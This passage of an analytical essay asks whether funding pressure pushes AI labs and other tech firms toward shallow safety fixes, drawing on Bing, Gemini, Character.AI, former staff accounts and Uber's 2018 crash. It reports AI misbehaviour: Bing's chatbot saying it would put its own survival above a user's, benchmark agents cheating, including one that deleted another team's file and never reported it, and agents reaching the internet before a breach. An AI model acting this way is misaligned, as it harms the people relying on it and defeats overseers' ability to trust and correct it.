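The promise about evaluators is the clearest case of Anthropic doing what it said it would. Anthropic made the promise without waiting for competitors and kept it within three months, during the run-up to its listing. Evaluators with real access could also find shallow repairs that the public would never hear about, so the promise would have been risky for a company that wanted to hide them.

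The record on slowing down is less consistent. The November delay fitted the September essay better than it fitted the prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. But the delay was much smaller than what Amodei wanted the law to require.

None of the November delays is a binding rule like the one Anthropic gave up in February. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time, and says the company could extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company has the money to wait. The embedded evaluators could report what Anthropic changed during the six weeks, and whether it started training because the work was done or because the time was up.

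## Fix choices at Google, Microsoft and Character.AI

Anthropic could afford to delay a model because investors had already given it the money. Google and Microsoft have paid for most of their AI work with money from their older businesses. Microsoft made a profit of about $72 billion in the financial year in which its Bing chatbot failed, and Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in the year of its Gemini failure. Neither needed a funding round to keep training models, so if capital raises drive narrow fixes, they should have made fewer of them. Character.AI, a chatbot startup that ran out of money, is the opposite case.

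Google and Microsoft have shareholders, who can sell if growth disappoints, so the comparison tests the effect of needing new money rather than of having owners.

### Microsoft's limits on Bing chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft gave testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine that used a model from OpenAI. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot was hostile. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. During a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

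Microsoft said on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Two days later it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answer within five questions, so Microsoft gave up little by imposing the limit.

Microsoft raised the limit after four days, but only to six questions per conversation. By mid-March the limit was 15, the length at which the company had said the trouble could start, and by June it was 30.

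The limit was a sensible first mitigation but a very narrow fix, because it gave users less time to provoke the model without changing the model itself. Microsoft also let users choose between more creative and more precise answers, and the chatbot began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings. Public reports of threats from the chatbot became much rarer even as Microsoft raised the limit, so the company may have made a deeper repair that it never described. Microsoft had also missed a warning in November 2022, when a user in an early test complained on its support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, the internal name of the Bing chatbot.

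Microsoft wasn't raising capital, but potential revenue growth and its rivalry with Google still gave it a reason to restore longer chatbot conversations quickly. On launch day, its executives told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

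### Google's suspension of images of people

A year later, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew German soldiers from 1943 as Black and Asian people and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended Gemini's generation of all images of people on 22 February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, named two causes the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

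Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, expected the feature for making images of people to return within weeks. Google did not restore it until 28 August, with a new image model, Imagen 3, and at first only for paying subscribers using English. Google did not let the new version make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

Many outsiders suspected that hidden instructions were adding ethnic variety to users' requests. If so, a Google engineer could have edited those instructions in an afternoon, but the company kept the feature off for 27 weeks and replaced the underlying model. That looks like a root-cause fix, although outsiders couldn't check how much of the improvement came from the new model rather than from stricter refusals.

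The wait cost Google little, however. In the earlier formula, $d$ was 27 weeks, but $m$, the revenue lost per week, was close to zero for a company with annual sales of $350 billion. A second embarrassment would have cost much more. Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% on the Monday after the suspension, which took roughly $80 billion off its value. Other news may have contributed, but insofar as shareholders were reacting to Gemini, they were pushing Google towards caution.

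### What the two companies did later

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without the safety report it had promised governments for major releases. It called the release experimental and said it had tested the model. It published a short report in mid-April, which critics said lacked detail. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

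The testing behind Google's late report may have been thorough, so the delay doesn't count as a narrow fix. But Google, in a hurry to match OpenAI, fell behind on its safety paperwork much as xAI did with Grok 4 that July, even though Google had no raise to prepare for.

Microsoft's later fixes ranged from shallow to deep. In December 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones found that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures, and asked the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft kept it available. In March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Within days Microsoft had blocked a handful of phrases from prompts, including "pro choice" and "four twenty". Blocking words is one of the shallowest fixes a lab can make, and Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, chose it after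 three months' warning. The broadcaster CNBC then typed in "car accident" and still got images of pools of blood and mutilated faces.

That May, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that AI can search a user's past activity. Security researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data. Microsoft postponed the launch, encrypted the data, made the feature optional and didn't release it widely until April 2025. The company's finances hardly changed between the two episodes, so they can't explain why it responded differently. A more likely reason is that Recall alarmed the business customers who bring in much of Microsoft's revenue, while few of them cared about the image generator.

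### Gray Swan's cheating rates

These are only a few episodes, and each company had a different problem to fix. Testing every company's models on the same tasks would allow a cleaner comparison. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched such a test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). For each of 20 models, the benchmark reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

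According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Main source of money for AI |
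|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Private investors |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Private investors, then a listing in November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Profits, with some borrowing |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Private investors, then SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Profits, with some borrowing |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in this table, whereas they should be near the bottom if dependence on investors made models cheat. Google has the least need of outside money, and one of its models came last. But xAI has raised a great deal and did almost as badly, so labs that depend more on investors don't consistently rank higher either.

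Models from the same company also differ widely. Google's two models in the table are almost 55 percentage points apart, though they have the same owners and funding. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Gaps like these probably come from how a company trained each model, or from how much effort it put into a cheap model compared with its best one.

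Small score differences near the top mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others gets 4%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

How careful a lab appears also depends on the test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures resistance to hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A reader who saw only that benchmark might conclude that Google was the most careful lab.

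Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. It pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter has chaired the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and an OpenAI model ranked first. There is no sign that these ties affected the scores. Gray Swan publishes its data but keeps the test items private, which stops labs from training on them but makes the results harder for others to check.

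Even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence about how labs fix problems, because it measures outcomes rather than the choices that led to them. OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face breach to stop rewarding cheating, and Astra's 0.8% is consistent with its having done so. But penalties for detected cheating could produce a similar score, with the risk of hidden cheating that Hochberg described. Grok's 50.9% could mean that xAI patched the problem badly or that it never tried to fix it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scores from before and after a known repair, and an account of what the lab changed.

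### Character.AI's steps on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of which act as friends or romantic partners. Two former Google engineers founded it, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October.

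| Date | Legal pressure | What Character.AI did for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Reminders that characters aren't real, a notice after an hour of use, stricter filters |
| December 2024 | Two families in Texas sue | A separate, more cautious model for teenagers, with filters on what they write and read |
| March 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Weekly summaries of a teenager's activity for parents |
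| September 2025 | More families sue, and the FTC opens an inquiry | |
| October and November 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | A daily time limit, then an end to open-ended chat |

Character.AI's fixes became more extensive over thirteen months. Notices and filters left the model unchanged. The teen model changed how characters responded, but teenagers could still talk to an artificial companion for as long as they liked, and they could avoid the restrictions by giving a false age. In November 2025, Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors and began introducing stronger age checks.

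Most of these steps came soon after a lawsuit or an official inquiry, but that doesn't mean each lawsuit caused the next fix. Character.AI announced the teen model three days after the Texas families sued, which is too little time to build and test a model, so that lawsuit can only have hastened the announcement. The October 2025 ban is easier to link to outside pressure, because the company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports when it explained the decision.

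If Trout is right, a startup short of cash is likely to neglect safety to keep its users. Character.AI did let teenagers keep chatting for more than a year after Garcia sued, but it then gave them up as customers even though it was losing money every month.

The accounts it later filed in court suggest one reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company had said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. If they accounted for a tenth of both figures, they cost $1 million a month in computing and brought in at most $530,000. On these assumptions, $m$ was negative and the deepest fix available saved money.

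That estimate is rough because teenagers may have chatted more than adults, and some had surely registered as adults. A large young audience can also be worth more to a future investor or buyer than it earns today, so a company hoping to raise money might have kept its teenage users at a loss. But the ban doesn't seem to have hurt advertising sales, which Character.AI had begun in mid-2025. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million over 13 months that included the ban.

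### The bankruptcy and sale

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including Garcia's. Google was a defendant because it had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. Character.AI still filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

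Character.AI said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Some of the ways Character.AI saved money could have made safety work harder. Bot Mutiny reports that the company cut staff and stopped developing its own models from scratch, adapting freely available ones instead. Many employees also left because they doubted the company would survive. Moving to a new underlying model means repeating much of the safety training and testing, and the company had fewer people to do it.

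Two days after the filing, and nearly a year after the ban on teenage chat, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address the company's "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", including child safety and age checks (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

Their concern soon widened to the users' data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. The bidder, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had kept its owner secret until a judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind it, Octave Advisors.

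Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The buyer will not receive minors' accounts or data, and it says it will keep Character.AI's safety standards. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

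Lawsuits give a firm worth this little much less reason to fix root causes than they give Google, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The two bids add up to a little over $52 million. In the earlier worked example, a recurrence did $500 million of harm, and a company worth $52 million could pay for only about a tenth of that, even with no other debts. With $s$ at 0.1, the patch costs $26 million and the root-cause fix $37 million, so a selfish company would choose the patch.

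### Funding, competition and liability as causes

Microsoft made a narrow fix to Bing in 2023 and a shallower one to its image generator in 2024, when it wasn't raising capital. A company can therefore choose a narrow fix without the pressure of a raise, and being profitable doesn't guarantee a deep one. This weakens the claim that investors' money is the main cause, but raises could still add pressure at labs that depend on them. Testing that would require a company such as Microsoft and a startup in the middle of a raise to face the same failure at the same time. The closest case is Grok's undressing scandal of January 2026, when the systems of both Google, which is funded by profits, and OpenAI, which is funded by investors, refused similar requests.

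Competition explains the Bing and Gemini cases better than funding does. Microsoft was the challenger in search and had billions to gain from a chatbot that people used, so it restored long conversations quickly. Google had a dominant business to protect, and Gemini's images of people added almost nothing to that business. By March 2025 Google was trying to catch up in AI, and it published its safety report late. But almost any decision by a large technology company can be described as a response to a rival, which makes the explanation suspect. It also doesn't easily explain Recall, which Microsoft held back for most of a year while promoting a new line of AI computers.

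Both companies that made deep fixes had less to lose from the fix than from another failure. Google lost little by suspending a minor feature, and Character.AI may have saved money by turning teenagers away. If the problems had recurred, Google risked heavy public ridicule and Character.AI risked large penalties from courts and regulators. Neither case is a good test of what a company does when a deep fix would take away a large part of its income.

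Legal pressure has the clearest record at Character.AI, as it did with Grok, where the restrictions followed regulators' deadlines. But it is slow, since the families could sue only after their children had been harmed, and Character.AI took 13 months from the first of those lawsuits to end open-ended chat for minors. Legal pressure also works best on companies with plenty to lose, so a large raise can strengthen it by making a lab more worth suing and better able to pay for damages and fixes.

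## What former staff say about money and safety

The fixes that Google, Microsoft and Character.AI chose are public, but outsiders mostly have to guess at the reasons. Former employees may know more. Several have said publicly that OpenAI or Anthropic puts something ahead of safety, though they disagree about what. Blaming competition or a chief executive's priorities isn't evidence about investors, and someone who worked on one team may never have seen how the company chose fixes elsewhere.

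### OpenAI's critics in 2024 and early 2025

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's broader research.

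Leike knew first-hand how OpenAI had treated his team, which he said had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Investors who expect growth could plausibly make a lab favour products when computing power is short. But Leike blamed the company's leaders, and he described neglected research rather than a superficial fix to a product. Neglecting research could still lead to superficial fixes, because a lab may then have no root-cause fix available when something goes wrong.

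Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. That August he told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In June he and twelve other current and former AI lab employees had signed an open letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. This is a general argument and doesn't describe any particular decision.

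Kokotajlo came closer to the claim about narrow fixes in October 2026, when he testified under subpoena to the New York City Council. He said safety fixes might turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later" (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so this is an informed outsider's forecast. His example was that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the internet before the Hugging Face breach. That is evidence of poor monitoring, but it doesn't show why OpenAI made a shallow repair.

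Steven Adler, who led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, left in late 2024 and announced his exit in January 2025. He blamed competition, writing that even a lab that wants to be responsible is in "a really bad equilibrium" because others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes every lab to speed up. Nolan reports that on the day Adler posted this, Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Altman's remark is good evidence that a competitor can change a lab's schedule within days. Adler didn't mention investors or describe a safety fix that OpenAI had rushed.

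### Advertising and the exits of February 2026

Of the former employees, Zoë Hitzig wrote most directly about revenue. She spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape its safety policies and how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She resigned in February 2026, after the company put advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay.

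Hitzig doesn't object to advertising as such, since models are expensive to run. OpenAI had promised to label the ads, stop them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. Gizmodo reports that she believes the privacy promise is true for now but sees nothing that would hold the company to it. She worries that a business built on ad revenue will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

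The mechanism she describes would also affect safety fixes. A subscriber pays the same for one question a day as for eight hours of conversation, but a company that sells ads usually earns more when people stay longer. If OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering and people used it less, it would lose ad revenue as well as subscriptions. Advertising therefore raises $m$, the revenue lost for each week of a fix in the earlier formula, when the failure is one that users enjoy.

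Ads have this effect whether or not the company is raising money, though investors may value the extra growth. Hitzig's warning is also a prediction, which later events can test. Forty-two state attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising, use of customer data and internal policies, and this may produce some of the documents needed to test the prediction.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. In a two-page letter, he warned that "the world is in peril". Gizmodo quotes him as blaming a series of connected crises, not only AI or biological weapons. He also wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

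Sharma announced his exit three days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion raise and about two weeks before it weakened its safety policy. He was senior enough that he might have known about either beforehand. But the pressures he mentioned could be commercial, competitive or personal, and he named no decision that they had changed. His plan to study poetry and become "invisible" suggests that he wasn't trying to build a case against the company.

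OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation, Tech Brew reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. If OpenAI actually fired her for these objections, it punished her for resisting a feature that could bring in users and revenue. Even then, nothing public connects the dispute over the launch to investors.

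### Why OpenAI moved safety staff under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left the company. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

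OpenAI had already closed three teams with related work.

| Team | What happened |
|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded its seven-person team in February 2026, after 16 months |

Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became "chief futurist" and resigned from OpenAI four days before Heidecke's exit became public.

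Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July change in a memo to staff. He wrote that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product.

Both sides can find support in the HH episode. The flattery came partly from reward signals, so safety staff who worked alongside the people training the model might have removed the cause with little effort before anyone outside saw the flattery. But once OpenAI had trained HH, its own testers disliked it and the company released it anyway. By then, preventing the release depended on whether someone who wasn't responsible for releasing models could stop it. Chen's arrangement could therefore make it easier to fix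 root causes during training but harder to delay or withdraw a finished product.

Chen also told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He was a serving executive with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. His account supports the view that speed makes safety work harder, but he didn't say whether the speed came from investors, competitors or technical progress.

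Heidecke's exit by itself adds very little evidence, because the coverage includes Chen's explanation but none from Heidecke. Gizmodo, which joked about how often OpenAI's safety leaders leave, acknowledged there was no direct evidence that the company had cut safety procedures to release products faster.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, seven weeks before the company published its prospectus. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

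According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that the labs' safety work isn't enough for the pressure they are under, though he didn't accuse them of faking it. He said researchers who see the danger carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thinks private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

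Coxon then said in an interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This counts against the claim about capital, at least at Anthropic. He worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". An admission that weakens the speaker's own case is usually more believable than an accusation, but Coxon trained models and had been there for only four months, so he could easily have missed a poor fix to a released product.

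A month later Coxon told the New York City Council that AI companies have a startup mindset: "Move fast, break things, fix them later." He accepted that this works for a photo-sharing app (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). According to Stan, Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. If so, labs may struggle to find the cause of a failure even when they want to fix it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that they were focused on safety.

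Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The company did not officially reply to Coxon in the first days, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied and largely agreed with him. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

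Some people suspected a publicity stunt before the listing. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) calls this unlikely, because banks selling shares wouldn't want the company's alignment lead to say publicly that it has no plan. Coxon's finances also make it less likely. He left two months before he would have owned his first Anthropic shares, and told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI shares, so his criticism of OpenAI could have cost him money too.

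Within days of the resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. They may already have been planning to say so. But a resignation can influence what labs do next even when it reveals little about how they made past decisions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

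| | What the researchers say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job | It doesn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident |
| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked IT to remove | She and the others violated clear policies on sensitive information |
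| Balesni | He removed sensitive details before sharing material outside, and senior staff supported his work | There was a pattern of misconduct, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They deny being the source for an article in The Information about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Wang says she once opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

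The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. They could have followed the practice of a month earlier and still broken a rule as OpenAI now reads it. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found several violations, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company hasn't disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the violations were.

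The letter doesn't mention investors, revenue or a capital raise. Balesni went further on X, writing that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Those interests could be its share price, its technical secrets or its reputation. Altman had put off OpenAI's listing the month before, so fear of upsetting an imminent share sale doesn't explain the timing well. A company, whoever owns it, also has ordinary reasons to punish leaks about how it builds its best model.

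The dismissals are relevant to one attempt to fix a root cause. Korbak had been trying to find out why it had become harder to monitor Astra-class models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI had required this monitoring for its most capable models after the Hugging Face breach, and it becomes a weaker safeguard as the reasoning becomes less informative. By Korbak's account, OpenAI was funding a search for the cause, which counts in its favour, but it then fired one of the people doing that work. No public information shows whether the work stopped.

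Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their firing to limit outside auditors, and that remaining staff are now afraid to speak up. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If staff stay silent, the public will hear less about shallow safety fixes at OpenAI, whatever the cause of those fixes.

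### What the accounts are worth as evidence

None of the nine people in the table below ties a capital raise to a particular fix.

| Person | What the person blames | What the person was placed to see |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Leaders' priorities | Resources for long-term safety research |
| Kokotajlo | Financial incentives to avoid oversight | OpenAI until April 2024 |
| Adler | The race between labs | Safety work on launches until late 2024 |
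| Hitzig | Advertising revenue | How OpenAI built and priced its models |
| Mrinank Sharma | Unspecified pressures | Research on Anthropic's safeguards |
| Coxon | The race and a startup mindset | Model training, including four months at Anthropic |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | OpenAI's corporate interests, in Balesni's words | Safety research, and for two of them the Hugging Face inquiry |

The employees who described GPT-4o's approval and the former xAI staff who described Grok's training gave more detail about specific choices. They talked about user growth and didn't mention a capital raise either.

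The weight of this silence depends on how likely these people were to notice investor pressure and report it. If such pressure did produce narrow fixes, and each of the nine had a 10% chance of seeing it and saying so, the chance that all nine would say nothing is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. A reader who started with even odds that the pressure existed would then lower them to about 28%. If each person's chance was 30%, the same reader would go down to about 4%. The 10% figure seems more realistic, because most of the nine didn't work on repairs to released products and few would have attended meetings with investors. Three of them also wrote together, so their silence counts for less than three separate silences would.

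Staff who leave in protest aren't typical. They are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues, and reporters quote the most dramatic parts of what they write. Some also have new loyalties. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts warn of fast and dangerous progress. Fired employees have a reason to make the company look bad, and the company has a reason to defend firing them.

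Other pressures discourage former staff from criticising labs. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to take back vested shares from those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual. People who still hold shares in a private company also depend on it to arrange sales, and they lose money if their criticism lowers its value. Coxon may be unusual in having been willing to speak while holding OpenAI shares.

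Some current staff and executives share the view that competition drives the labs. Hubinger agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were among those who signed a joint statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Executives may prefer this explanation because it puts the blame on everyone, but the critics had given it too.

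Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, described a decision in more detail than most of the nine. He told the New York council that he had sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. According to Stan, Turner said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. If that is right, a company with no need to raise money cut short a safety review. The decision concerned a contract rather than a fix to a safety problem, but the haste resembles what critics attribute to investors at other companies.

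The count of nine leaves out the testimony in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission for profit. Sworn testimony would be stronger evidence than resignation posts, because lawyers can ask who made a decision and confront the witness with messages from the time. Musk owns a competitor, so his own claims call for caution. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Adler, submitted a brief about who should run the company, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission. The count would change if a witness testified that OpenAI delayed a safety fix because of a funding round, but not if the testimony was that investors wanted a different corporate structure.

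## Safety fixes at Uber, Zenefits, Zoom and Meta

Former AI lab staff described commercial pressure in general terms but rarely explained why a company chose a particular fix. Decisions at some other technology companies are better documented because someone died, a regulator investigated or employees leaked documents. At most of these companies, engineers understood the cause of the problem far better than an AI lab does when its model misbehaves.

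### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running software from Uber's self-driving unit, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the software detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian.

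| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, because it saw nothing in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | Predicted that the object would stay still or keep to the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
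| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators regularly encountered jaywalkers and trained for them.

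Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". When only very hard braking could prevent a crash, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the wait began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a danger that didn't exist. After the second passed, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash completely, not just make it less severe.

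The delay was a narrow fix for needless hard braking, which happened because Uber's software often misidentified what was in front of the car. The delay spared passengers some of the jolts but didn't make the software more accurate. It also left the operator to notice real emergencies unaided.

The NTSB accepted that such a delay can be reasonable in a system under development if other protections are in place. But Uber disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

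Removing the delay alone might not have saved Herzberg. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Braking immediately at the software's maximum would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. But Uber had limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The best chance to save her came several seconds earlier and depended on fixing the perception problem.

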